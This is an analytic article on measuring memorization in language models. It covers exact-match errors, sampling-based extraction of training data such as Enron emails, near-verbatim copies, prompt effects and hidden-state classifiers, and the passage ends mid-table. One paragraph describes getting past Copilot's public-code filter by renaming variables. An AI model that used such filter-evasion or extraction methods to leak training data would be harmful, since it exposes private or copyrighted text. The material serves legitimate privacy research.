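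## Memorized text that fails the match

A model that fails to complete a text may still have stored it. A single wrong token makes the whole match fail, so long targets can often fail even when the error rate per token is low. If a model predicts each token of a stored passage correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it reproduces 82% of 10-token targets but only 36% of 50-token targets (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364). Exact match classifies the other 64% as non-memorized.

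Real errors tend to cluster in certain passages, which reduces this effect. If the model got every token right in half of the passages and 96% of tokens right in the other half, its average accuracy would still be 98%, but it would reproduce about 56% of the 50-token targets exactly. Idioms avoid most of the problem because the target is a single word, but the model can still give another word a slightly higher probability, and the prompt can still be a poor cue.

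### Likely targets that never rank first

Greedy decoding misses a target if any of its tokens ranks second, however probable the target is as a whole. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B. The first 36 tokens of a 50-token target all rank first, but the 37th ranks second, so greedy decoding picks a different token and the output then diverges from the target. Given the correct 37th token, the model ranks each of the remaining 13 first. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the whole target in 16.2% of attempts.

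Hayes and colleagues therefore define extraction in terms of repeated attempts. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples include the target at least once with probability p or higher. Let q be the generation probability of the target. All n samples miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

If one sample produces the target with probability q = 0.162, at least one of ten samples produces it with probability 1 − 0.838¹⁰, or 83%, and 14 samples are enough for 90%. A researcher can calculate these probabilities without sampling, because a single forward pass gives q. Hayes and colleagues also drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with the formula.

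They then tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company messages in the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With sampling and unlimited attempts, the rates levelled off at 9.04% and 16.07%.

Some of these additional matches could be luck, since a model given enough attempts will eventually produce some text it never saw. As a control, Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection. With 500,000 attempts, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the target text for 0.3% of the control emails and 4.4% of the Enron passages. Spam is an imperfect control for office email, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the additional matches come from memorization.

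Half a million attempts per passage is far more than most researchers would make. Tiwari and Suh considered 30 attempts, using Llama and OPT (an older family of open models from Meta), and found that greedy decoding understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14. They count a sequence as leaked within 30 attempts if its generation probability is above 1/30, which gives it at least a 64% chance of appearing. Sampling needed between 3 and 81 attempts to overtake greedy decoding, depending on the dataset and the sampling method.

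With few attempts, greedy decoding finds more memorized passages than random sampling, because it can produce passages that a random sample rarely would. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of Enron passages with at least a 50% chance of being generated at least once approached the greedy rate only after 17 samples.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can reverse a comparison between models. On the Enron passages, Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling for every number of attempts that Hayes and colleagues tried.

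Sampling still misses some memorized text. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized many passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that it would almost never produce.

Repeated sampling is also less suitable for single words than for passages. Suppose a model has never seen an idiom but gives its last word a 10% probability from meaning alone. Greedy decoding would probably produce another word, but ten samples would include the right one 65% of the time. For idioms, sampling would therefore find some memorized cases that greedy decoding misses, but it would also produce many more false matches.

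### Outputs that differ by a few tokens

A model can also recite a text with small changes. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues repeated Carlini and colleagues' experiment but counted a passage as memorized if the output had a BLEU score above 0.75 against the true continuation. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. This looser rule found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching. Ippolito and colleagues warned that the rule could err in both directions, and that a human reader might not regard every output it counted as a copy.

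A product can hide memorized text from an exact-match test. With an option on to block suggestions that matched public code, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. When researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names. The researchers then built a stricter filter for other models, which blocked every sequence of a certain length that occurred in the training data. Those models still produced near-copies with misspellings, altered punctuation or "&" in place of "and".

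BLEU gives a score for one output. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) instead estimates the total probability that a model produces any near-copy, defined as a continuation within five token edits of a 50-token target. Since there are too many near-copies to score each one, the method searches for the probable ones:

1. Start from the prompt and keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step.
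2. Extend each of these by its 40 most probable next tokens, then keep the best 20 again.
3. After the last step, add up the probabilities of all finished continuations within five edits of the target.

The sum is a lower bound because the search may discard some near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the sum was 89% of the probability that the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples.

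They applied the method to the whole novel with the three sizes of Llama 2, and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. When they allowed near-copies, they could extract 240 passages from the 7B model, 535 from the 13B model and 4,324 from the 70B model. Requiring the exact wording would have missed 76 of the passages from the 7B model and 1,606 of those from the 70B model, roughly a third of each.

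For 1,289 of the passages missed in the 70B model, the exact target had a probability of zero. The sampling method allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a single target token outside the top 40 rules out the whole target. One passage had a verbatim probability of 0 but a near-verbatim probability of 0.863, which means Llama 2 70B would produce a near-copy of it in about six of every seven attempts.

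The differences are often trivial. In one passage, the two versions differ only in the space after a dash ("money— that" and "money—that"), and the near-verbatim probability is 0.777. The researchers suggest that Llama may have trained on several editions of the novel. If so, an exact-match label can depend on which edition the target comes from. Ignoring spacing would fix this mismatch, but not those caused by spelling or syntax.

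A test of OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data makes it possible to compare the effect of allowing edits with that of sampling:

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling (probability of at least 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to 5 edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Either change alone more than doubles the rate, and the two together raise it about fourfold. The rates on 5,000 control passages stayed close to zero even with five edits, so the additional matches are unlikely to be false.

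Allowing for errors works less well when the target is short. Tiwari and Suh compared the probability of exact four-token names with the total probability of all versions with one or two wrong tokens. For 85% to 95% of the names, the versions with errors were together no more probable than the exact name. After a wrong token, the model continues from its own mistake, which usually leads it further from the name.

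When a completion that departed from the training text was more probable than the exact text, the model had not always memorized that text. One training text misspelled the name of the former Spanish prime minister Mariano Rajoy as "Mariano Rahoy". The model gave the misspelling a probability of 0 and the correct spelling a probability of 0.97. A rule that allowed one wrong token would label the misspelled text as memorized, although the model had evidently learned the name from other texts.

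### Counting the tokens that rank below first

Edit distance can make a small gap in memory look large, because one wrong token often leads to others. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use a measure that avoids this. For a target of n tokens, they count the k tokens that do not rank first when the model has all the correct earlier tokens in front of it:

k = number of positions t where sₜ is not the most probable token after p, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁

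Their example is the invented text "Alice's ID is 123 456 789", with each digit as a token. Given "Alice's ID is 1", the model continues with "23 456 666", so the last three digits are wrong. But if someone corrects the first of these to 7, the model then produces 8 and 9. Only one of the eight generated tokens needs correcting, so k is 1 and n is 8. An exact match under greedy decoding is the case where k is 0.

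Chen and Shokri measured k for Pythia 6.9B on 7,000 passages from seven parts of the Pile, using the last ten tokens of each passage as the target. On average, k was 0 for 10.5% of the passages, 1 for 8.2% and 2 for 10.6%. An exact-match test would put nearly a fifth of the passages in the non-memorized group because of one or two tokens. The results varied greatly by type of text. More than 40% of the code from GitHub had a k of 0, while most passages from the discussion site Hacker News had a k between 4 and 6.

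Chen and Shokri go too far in describing all passages with a k above 0 as partially memorized. A model also ranks many tokens of unseen text first, as OLMo 2 32B did for 58% of one-token targets in control passages. If a model did this at the same rate, independently for each of ten tokens, k would be 1 for about 3% of unseen passages and 2 for about 10%. Chen and Shokri found 8.2% for a k of 1, which is well above this estimate, and 10.6% for a k of 2, which is almost the same. The calculation is rough because it uses a rate from another model and other text, but it suggests that a k of 2 in ten tokens may not be evidence of memorization. As with exact matches, the count needs a baseline from control text.

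They also propose a way to recover passages with a low k. At each step, it considers the 20 most probable tokens and compares the model's probability for each with that of a much smaller model, Pythia 70M. The score of a token is

2 × P(large model) / (1.5 × P(small model) + 0.5)

Suppose the large model gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and the word from the training text 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.6 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks the common word. The new method scores the common word at about 0.7 and the training word at about 1.4, so it picks the training word. The idea is that a small model has memorized less, so a word with a high probability only in the large model is more likely to be memorized. The method recovered some passages with a k of 1 or 2 that greedy decoding had missed.

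For a one-word target, k can usually only be 0 or 1, so the target's rank and probability are more informative.

### Prompts that fail to bring out the text

Memorized text can also fail the match because of the prompt, when a different one might have produced the target exactly. Even moving the split between prompt and target by one token can change the result. In the four-token names that Tiwari and Suh tested, the last token was on average 5 to 10 times as probable as the first. A model that can't start a name may finish it easily once the prompt includes the first part.

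Errors in the prompt can also prevent recall. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*, took 1,000 sequences from the Pile, each with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix. They shuffled the prefix, or deleted, inserted or replaced some of its tokens, and measured how much of the true suffix the models still produced. Their rule for memorization is much looser than an exact match, and in its simplest form requires only that the output contain more than half of the suffix's distinct tokens, in any order.

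Deleting, inserting or replacing four tokens lowered this score by around 0.2, and shuffling lowered it most. The score fell furthest for text with little repetition. Deleting 16 tokens lowered it by 0.35 for such text, compared with 0.01 for repetitive text, where the remaining tokens often contain the same information. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. A typing error or a missing line in a researcher's copy of a text could therefore make a match fail at any model size.

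Zhang and colleagues found that changes to the prefix affected memorized passages more than others. Stoehr and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-Neo 125M, where changing a token in the prefix altered the output less for memorized passages. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. A non-memorized passage already has low overlap with the true suffix, so its score has little room to fall. Stoehr and colleagues presumably compared each output with the model's output before the change, since their non-memorized outputs matched at most ten tokens of the true text. If so, recitation is more stable than ordinary output, but it still fails when the prompt changes enough.

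Some prompts that bring out a stored text look nothing like its opening. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, used an automatic search to find strings of tokens that make a model produce a given quotation. They count the quotation as memorized if the search finds several sufficiently different strings, with the number depending on the quotation's length and on how well the model predicts it. They compared this test with ordinary completion on 95 famous quotations:

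| Pythia model | Completed from the quotation's own opening | Produced from enough different strings |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 67% | 20% |
| 410M | 76% | 40% |
| 1.4B | 73% | 71% |
| 6.9B | 55% | 84% |
| 12B | 46% | 83% |

The largest model completes the fewest quotations, but the search suggests that it has memorized many of those it failed to complete. For the smallest models, the search misses more memorized quotations than the completion test does, so neither method finds every memorized quotation.

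A search this flexible can also make a model produce text it never saw, as the remark by Jalen Brunson showed. Dang and Mohaisen found no strings that produced any of 1,000 random token sequences, but random sequences are much harder to elicit than fluent English. Their better control uses the same quotations with one or two words changed. Only 3 of the 95 altered quotations counted as memorized by Pythia 6.9B. During the search for the altered wordings, the model produced the original wording of 94, which is good evidence that it had stored the originals.

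A chat template can also suppress recall. In the same test, the chat version of Llama 2 7B recalled 89.5% of the quotations without its chat template and 20% with it. The rate fell from 82.1% to 68.4% for Qwen3 14B, and from 37.9% to less than 25% for Mistral 7B. The template doesn't change the weights, so the models store the same text either way.

Finally, a prompt can give the model the option of not answering. Li and colleagues' first prompt for celebrities and their parents did this with an "I don't know" example. An exact-match rule treats that reply like any wrong name. When the researchers gave LLaMA-2 7B only the prompt's written introduction, without the six worked examples, the model failed to give correct answers. Labels based on the introduction alone would have marked all of these facts as not memorized, even though the model answered many of the same questions when it had examples.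 It is better to record refusals separately, or to run a different prompt before assigning those items to a group.

### How mislabelling affects a comparison

A researcher who compares the two groups has to allow for both kinds of error at once. GPT-2 large completed 48.2% of Haviv and colleagues' idioms, which can serve as the match rate for a worked example. Assume also that the model matches 10% of targets it has not stored and 90% of those it has. If S is the share of targets it has stored, the match rate is

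0.482 = 0.9 × S + 0.1 × (1 − S)

which gives S = (0.482 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4775, or about 47.8%. For a list of 4,000 prompts, the groups would be:

| | Stored | Not stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized group | 1,719 | 209 | 1,928 |
| Non-memorized group | 191 | 1,881 | 2,072 |
| Total | 1,910 | 2,090 | 4,000 |

The match rate is almost equal to the true share of stored targets only because two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In the memorized group, 209 of 1,928 prompts (10.8%) are false matches, while 191 of the 2,072 prompts in the non-memorized group (9.2%) have stored targets that the match missed.

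These errors make the groups look more alike than they should. Suppose some feature averages 0.60 for stored targets and 0.40 for the others. Each group contains some members of the other kind, so the averages are about 0.58 for the memorized group and 0.42 for the non-memorized group. The observed difference is 0.16 instead of 0.20. In general, the true difference shrinks by a factor of

1 − 0.108 − 0.092 = 0.80

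The 10% and 90% rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the model matched only 60% of the targets it had stored, the same 48.2% match rate would mean it had stored 76% of all targets. About 59% of the non-memorized group would then be memorized text that failed the match, and the observed difference between the groups would be only 36% of the true difference.

The calculation also assumes that mislabelling is unrelated to the feature being compared. False matches must have the same average for that feature as other targets the model has not stored, and missed memories must have the same average as other stored targets. Otherwise, the errors can exaggerate a difference or create one where none exists.

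The target word's frequency is an obvious case, because common words are easier to guess. Suppose half of the 4,000 targets are common words, and the model is equally likely to have stored common and rare ones. If all 209 false matches are common words, then common words make up 55% of the memorized group and 45% of the non-memorized group. A researcher might conclude that models memorize phrases more easily when they end in common words, even though the whole difference comes from guessing.

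## How the two groups differ in wording, confidence and hidden states

After sorting prompts by exact match, Li and colleagues compared the two groups on the wording of the texts, the probabilities the models gave to their own outputs, and the hidden states of the last layer. The first version of their paper, from March 2024, covers only LLaMA-2, idioms and celebrities' parents, and the later version adds the other models and datasets. Any difference between the groups could reflect recall, guessing or the set-up of the test.

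### Longer prompts, shorter targets

In the first version, LLaMA-2 7B completed idioms more often when the prompt was longer, and it completed every idiom of more than nine words. The later version reports the same tendency for Tang poems and LAMA-UHN, but no steady trend for proper nouns and disease terms.

Li and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt may help a model recall what it has memorized, but it may equally help the model guess, since every extra word is a clue. Many long idioms are also complete proverbs with fixed wording, such as "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush", whereas a short verb phrase like "play it by ear" has more possible endings. The idioms average 4.9 words, so the result for those with more than nine words probably depends on very few examples.

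Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a model more or less of the same passage, so that only the prompt length changed. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) took sequences that a model had completed exactly from 32 tokens and looked for the shortest prompt that still produced the whole target. For Pythia models and StarCoder, a family of code models, 16 tokens or fewer were often enough. So a model that has memorized a passage well may not need much of the prompt. This makes it harder to explain the trend for idioms by recall alone, although a 16-token prompt is still longer than most idioms.

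The rate at which the model failed to match an idiom's last word rose roughly in line with the number of letters in that word, with exceptions at five and eight letters. Li and colleagues think longer words may be more complex and therefore harder to memorize. But long words also tend to be rarer in English, which makes them harder to guess. They also split into more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake or reach the limit on output length.

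The first version also sorts idioms by the part of speech of their last word, leaving out any category with 20 idioms or fewer. Idioms that end in adverbs or prepositions had the highest match rates, and those that end in pronouns or proper nouns had the lowest. Nouns, the most common ending, were in between. Guessing could explain only part of the high rates. English has only a few dozen common words like "out", "off" and "up", but pronouns are also a small class and their match rates were low. Idioms that end in a pronoun may allow more than one pronoun, such as "it" or "them".

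The middling rate for nouns is compatible with the earlier finding by Tirumala and colleagues that models memorize nouns and numbers first, although Li and colleagues see a conflict. The earlier finding is about the order in which a model memorizes words during training, whereas the idiom result shows which words a finished model can supply.

Control text could separate some of these explanations. If a model also completes short words more often than long ones in sentences written after its training cutoff, at least part of the length effect is not caused by recall.

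### Frequency and type of text

In CelebrityParent, the question about the parent and the question about the child involve the same two names, so the names are equally frequent in both. Yet LLaMA-2 can often answer the parent question but not the child question. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues suggest that this may challenge earlier findings that models memorize frequent text more readily.

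It is probably better to hold constant how often the fact appears in each order than how often the names appear. "The Reversal Curse" found that a model that learns "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" does not automatically learn the reverse. Texts about a celebrity are also likely to name the celebrity first, so one order is likely to be more common.

Chen and colleagues could count frequencies directly because they tested only models with public training data, which ruled out Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Their 20 base models came from six families: Pythia, StarCoder, OpenLLaMA (an open reproduction of LLaMA) and three generations of OLMo. Their study is the closest to a repeat of the group comparison on newer models, but it doesn't include newer versions of the models that Li and colleagues used.

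Memorized sequences had more frequent tokens on average than unmemorized ones, but some sequences of rare tokens were memorized and some sequences of common tokens were not. Within a family, larger models memorized sequences with rarer tokens than smaller models did. Frequency counts weren't available for OLMo 3.

The way Chen and colleagues define the groups probably exaggerates the difference between them. They call a sequence memorized if all 32 output tokens match the target, and unmemorized if none do. But models often predict the next token correctly even in text they weren't trained on, so a sequence with no matching tokens is likely to be less predictable than ordinary text. Comparing these two extremes gives a bigger contrast than comparing exact matches with all other outputs.

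The memorized sequences also differ in type. Chen and colleagues divide them into structural text (such as code and mathematics), semi-structural text (such as legal documents) and free text:

| Model | Structural | Semi-structural | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 75.1% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| Pythia 12B | 74.3% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65.9% | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 58.7% | 13.2% | 28.1% |
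| OLMo 3 7B | 49.0% | 6.4% | 44.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 44.4% | 7.9% | 47.7% |

The larger model in each pair has a higher share of free text. Chen and colleagues think this may be because larger models understand language better, which helps them memorize it. Alternatively, small models may already have memorized most of the easy code and templates, leaving mainly free text for larger models to add. Comparisons between families are less informative because the corpora have different domains, and the researchers sampled 300,000 sequences from each domain.

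### Text of low intrinsic dimension

A more abstract property of a text is its intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points without losing much information. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two coordinates are enough to specify any point on it. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) applies this idea to text by using BERT to turn each token of a passage into a vector and treating the vectors as a cloud of points.

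To estimate the dimension of the cloud, he measures the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second-nearest, r₂. In many dimensions there is a lot of room at almost the same distance from a point, so the second neighbour is usually only a little farther away than the first. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the median ratio is

r₂ / r₁ = 2^(1/d)

This is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.08 for nine. Of Arnold's two sample texts, a website's privacy policy has an intrinsic dimension of 2.08, and a description of hippos, boats and the town of Nkhata Bay has one of 9.07.

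Arnold tested 1,000 passages from the Pile, each 150 tokens long, on models of the GPT-Neo family with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. He grouped the passages by the number of exact copies in the training data:

- **Fewer than 10 copies**: models of every size memorized passages of low dimension more readily.
- **10 to 99 copies**: the larger models still did so, but less markedly. The trend was slightly reversed for small models.
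- **100 to 999 copies**: intrinsic dimension made almost no difference.

The result for rare passages is harder to interpret because some of them may not be rare. Arnold counted only exact copies, and he acknowledges that near-copies account for most memorized text. A privacy policy, for example, may have few exact copies but appear on thousands of websites with only the company's name changed. Low-dimensional text could therefore be memorized more readily partly because models are trained on more versions of it. It may also be easier to complete without recall, so more of its exact matches could be wrongly counted as memorized. Arnold measured dimension with BERT and memorization with GPT-Neo, and the effect remains untested on LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma.

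### Higher probabilities for matched outputs

Models tend to give higher probabilities to outputs that match. The table shows some averages from the two versions of Li and colleagues' paper. In the non-memorized group, the probability is for the model's own, non-matching output.

| Model | Prompts | Memorized group | Non-memorized group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (first version) | Idioms | 0.397 | 0.270 | 0.127 |
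| LLaMA-3 8B | Idioms | 0.361 | 0.282 | 0.079 |
| Gemma 7B | Idioms | 0.405 | 0.257 | 0.148 |
| Mistral 7B | Idioms | 0.578 | 0.537 | 0.041 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | PopQA | 0.836 | 0.539 | 0.297 |

The difference is in the same direction in every row, but its size varies a lot. Mistral was almost as confident when it missed an idiom as when it completed one. This would make sense if many of its misses were good English, such as "the book" after "play it by".

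A model's confidence is usually higher when it is right, whether it recalled the answer or worked it out, so higher probabilities alone don't establish recall. Suppose a model has stored none of the targets for 200 prompts, and its probabilities are well calibrated, so that a word it gives a probability of 0.8 is correct 80% of the time. If its top word has a probability of 0.8 for the first 100 prompts and 0.2 for the rest, it matches 80 of the first 100 targets and 20 of the others. The average probability is then 0.68 among the matches and 0.32 among the misses, even though the model recalled none of the targets.

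For any calibrated model, the difference between the two averages is

Var(p) / (m × (1 − m))

where m is the mean of the top probabilities over all prompts and Var(p) is their variance. In the example, this is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. The first version gives variances of 0.0156 and 0.0219 for LLaMA-2 7B's two groups of idioms. With the spread these imply, a calibrated model would show a difference of about 0.11, close to the 0.127 that Li and colleagues found. LLaMA-2 7B may not be calibrated on idioms, but the calculation shows that a difference of this size is unsurprising even if recall plays no part.

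As a check, Li and colleagues also split the samples into two groups at random. This tests whether the difference might have arisen by chance, but not whether it comes from recall, because both random groups mix correct and incorrect answers. Correct completions of control text would make a more useful comparison group.

Chen and colleagues find a larger difference in newer models. In the later layers, memorized tokens often had a probability more than 0.5 higher than unmemorized ones. The same two explanations apply, and the extreme definition of the groups probably adds to the difference.

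### Different questions in the two groups

Another problem with the first version's CelebrityParent comparison is that its memorized group contains questions about a celebrity's parent that LLaMA-2 answered correctly, while its non-memorized group contains the reversed questions about the parent's child that it got wrong.

Li and colleagues' design keeps the names the same in both groups, as they intended, but the groups differ in the direction of the question as well as in whether the answer was right. A question about a famous person's mother usually has one answer, while a question about a parent's child may have several, which spreads the probability over several names even if the model has memorized them all.

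The researchers also averaged the probabilities differently for correct and incorrect answers. They used all the tokens of the parent's name for correct answers, but only the first four tokens of the output for incorrect ones, however long the name was. Tiwari and Suh found that the later tokens of a name are usually easier to predict than the first, so a long name would have a higher average than its own first four tokens.

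The prompt also affects the probabilities. The table compares the original prompt with the second one, which has no written introduction and no "I don't know" example:

| Prompt | Memorized: mean (variance) | Non-memorized: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.890 (0.0041) | 0.783 (0.0064) |
| Second | 0.921 (0.0038) | 0.816 (0.0101) |

Changing the prompt without changing the model's weights raised both averages by about 0.03, nearly a third of the difference between the groups. Li and colleagues think that the base model follows worked examples more easily than written instructions, and that removing the "I don't know" example made the wrong answers more varied.

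### Comparing the model with a less exposed one

One way to separate recall from ordinary confidence is to compare the model with another that is familiar with the same kind of text but has seen less of the particular text in question. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, do this for each token:

ω = log P(token | model under study) − log P(token | reference model)

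Suppose the model under study has memorized "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both it and the reference model will give "is" a high probability, so ω is close to zero for that word. Only the model under study gives the digits a high probability, because the number was in its training data, so ω is large for them.

Zhang, Shang and Li tested this with models trained with or without certain sequences, so they could measure how much training on a sequence raised the probability of each token. They used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to score how well ω picked out the tenth of tokens whose probability rose most. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

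With scores from Pythia 2.8B and gains measured on Pythia 6.9B, ω had an AUC of 0.95, while the model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Confidence did poorly because a token that any competent model predicts with a probability of 0.99 can gain almost nothing from training on the text. In another test, each measure's threshold was set to catch 90% of the memorized text. Confidence then wrongly flagged 16.5% of predictable text that the model had never seen, and ω flagged none.

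How well the method works depends on the reference model. A copy of the model under study with random noise added gave an AUC of only 0.58, compared with 1.00 for three references that had not seen the text. As a reference saw more of the tested sequences, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.49.

This makes the method hard to apply to idioms. Any model good enough to serve as a reference for LLaMA or Mistral was probably trained on many copies of "no pain, no gain". A smaller model from the same family may have memorized less, but it will also be worse at predicting text it has not memorized, so ω would partly measure general ability. The two models also need compatible tokenizers.

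### Averages and plots of hidden states

The hidden states of the two groups differ as well, according to Li and colleagues. In the first version, they report the mean and variance of the numbers in the last layer's hidden states. Both were lower for the memorized group:

| Prompts | Memorized: mean (variance) | Non-memorized: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Idioms | −0.0021 (1.603) | 0.0048 (1.753) |
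| CelebrityParent, second prompt | −0.0038 (0.468) | −0.0019 (0.796) |

The two groups' means hardly differ. For idioms, they differ by 0.007, about half a percent of the standard deviation. Averaging the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state discards almost everything that could distinguish one output from another.

The two groups' variances are further apart for CelebrityParent, but this may come from averaging the hidden states over an answer's tokens, because the average of several different vectors usually varies less than any one of them. Averaging would explain why the variances are so much lower for names than for idioms, whose last word is often a single token. It could also explain part of the difference between the groups, since the average is over six vectors for a correct name of six tokens but always over four for an incorrect answer.

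The later version plots each prompt's hidden states as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The two groups separate clearly for factual questions but only weakly for idioms.

A clear separation between the two groups could reflect the type of question rather than memorization. LAMA-UHN, for example, includes questions about people's native languages and their places of birth and death. Since the model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state, prompts answered by a language probably lie in a different part of the plot from prompts answered by a city. If the model recalls more native languages than birthplaces, the memorized and non-memorized groups will lie mostly in different areas, even if nothing in the hidden states distinguishes recall itself. Plotting each type of question separately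 would show how much of the separation remains. Idioms have no such types, which may be why their plot shows so little separation.

A weak separation is also inconclusive, because the plot shows only the two directions with the most variation, and the groups may differ along one of the thousands of others.

Chen and colleagues added random noise to the output of the first layer, with a standard deviation of 10% to 50% of the typical size of its values, and compared the model's internal states with and without the noise. In all the models, the noise changed the states most in the early layers, and the effect partly faded in later ones. It faded less for memorized sequences, so the processing of these sequences seems more sensitive to small errors. The researchers take this as a hint that memorized text relies on specific components. Unlike a plot, the experiment intervenes in the model, but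 it still compares perfectly predicted text with text the model got completely wrong.

### When the same name has different hidden states

Li and colleagues also used CelebrityParent to ask whether a name has a similar hidden state wherever it occurs. Suppose LLaMA-2 answers "Who is Elon Musk's mother?" with "Maye Musk", but fails when asked to name a child of Maye Musk. This gives hidden states for three names: the child in the first question, the parent in the answer, and the parent in the second question. The first version compares all three pairs. From most to least similar, they are:

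1. The child in the first question and the parent in the second question (two different names).
2. The parent in the answer and the parent in the second question (the same name twice).
3. The child in the first question and the parent in the answer (a correctly answered question).

The order was the same for cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and a measure of the angle between the vectors. The first version concludes that occurrences of the same name are not more similar. The later version leaves out the first pair and concludes that occurrences of the same concept are more similar. These conclusions contradict each other, but both fit the ranking above, in which two occurrences of the same name are more similar than a child and parent in a question and its answer, and less similar than a child and parent who both appear in questions.

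Position is a likely reason for this. The two most similar names both occur in questions given to the model, while the third occurs in an answer it generates. The recorded states may also be offset by one token. A generated token is predicted from the hidden state at the previous position, while the hidden state at an input token is used to predict the next token. If the researchers used the first kind of state for the generated name and the second for the names in the questions, the states would differ even for identical names.

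The comparison also lacks a control for memory. The correctly answered question has the least similar pair, but determining whether that matters would require the same measurement for questions about parents that LLaMA-2 answered incorrectly.

### Training a classifier to read the label

A more powerful method is to train a classifier to predict the group from the hidden state. Researchers usually use a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training it amounts to finding the direction that best separates the groups.

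Such a classifier needs to be tested on texts it was not trained on. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can almost always fit the training labels of about 800 idioms perfectly, even if the labels are random.

In 2023, researchers looked for a direction of this kind using famous quotations and the opening lines of famous books, with imitations written by GPT-4 as the comparison group. The direction they found for quotations also worked for openings, and vice versa. When they subtracted each direction from the hidden states of LLaMA-2 13B, the share of other famous quotations that the model completed exactly fell from 89.3% to 47.6% with one direction and 37.9% with the other. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. The fall in exact completions suggests that the directions are related to reciting text, but their success as classifiers could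 also come from differences between human writing and GPT-4's.

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports 99.9% accuracy on Pythia 1B, but the figure is partly circular. Slonski started with 100 speeches, licences, poems and similar texts that the model predicted with very high confidence, and paired each with a similar text that it had not memorized. He then found a single neuron that separated the two sets with 99% accuracy. Next, he used a neuron from the same layer to label two million tokens of other text, and trained the final classifiers on those labels. The 99.9% therefore measures how well a classifier can reproduce one neuron's labels from the same network's activity. And because he chose the original texts by confidence, the neuron may respond to confident prediction in general.

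More recent results for a Llama model come from Zhang, Shang and Li. They looked for a few directions in the hidden states that mark tokens with a high ω, then tested how well these directions separated memorized from non-memorized sequences:

| Model | AUC with 4 directions | AUC with 8 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.899 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.783 | 0.811 |

With eight directions, a memorized sequence scored higher than a non-memorized one in about 93% of pairs for Llama and 81% for Qwen. This method has a firmer basis than a classifier trained on confident predictions, because the directions come from a comparison with a reference model. However, the paper's main experiments with these two models used versions fine-tuned on mathematics problems or conversations. If this result also used those versions, the memorized text came from fine-tuning, and the result may not carry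 over to text from pretraining.

### What the classifier learns

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a classifier to distinguish a memorized text from a similar text the model had not memorized, with various neutral openings placed before each. It scored 1.000 on every model they tried, but with only two texts to tell apart, it could have learned which words each contained rather than detecting memorization.

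They therefore used a leave-one-out test, which works as follows:

1. Collect several memorized texts, such as the MIT software licence, and write a paraphrase of each in the same style. The licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase "Permission is explicitly denied".
2. Set one text and its paraphrase aside.
3. Train a classifier on the hidden states of all the others.
4. Test it on the pair it has not seen, then repeat with each pair in turn.

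Even comparing memorized originals with paraphrases can mislead, because the originals may share features unrelated to memorization. Rupa and Andy therefore repeated the test with two sets of non-memorized paraphrases. A classifier that detected only memorization would have scored 50%, but theirs reached roughly 70% for GPT-2 medium and 80% for Mistral 7B in the middle layers. Differences in wording could therefore account for most of the apparent memorization signal at that level of accuracy.

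Subtracting this baseline from the accuracy on memorized texts leaves the part that might reflect memorization:

| Model | Average over layers | Best layer |
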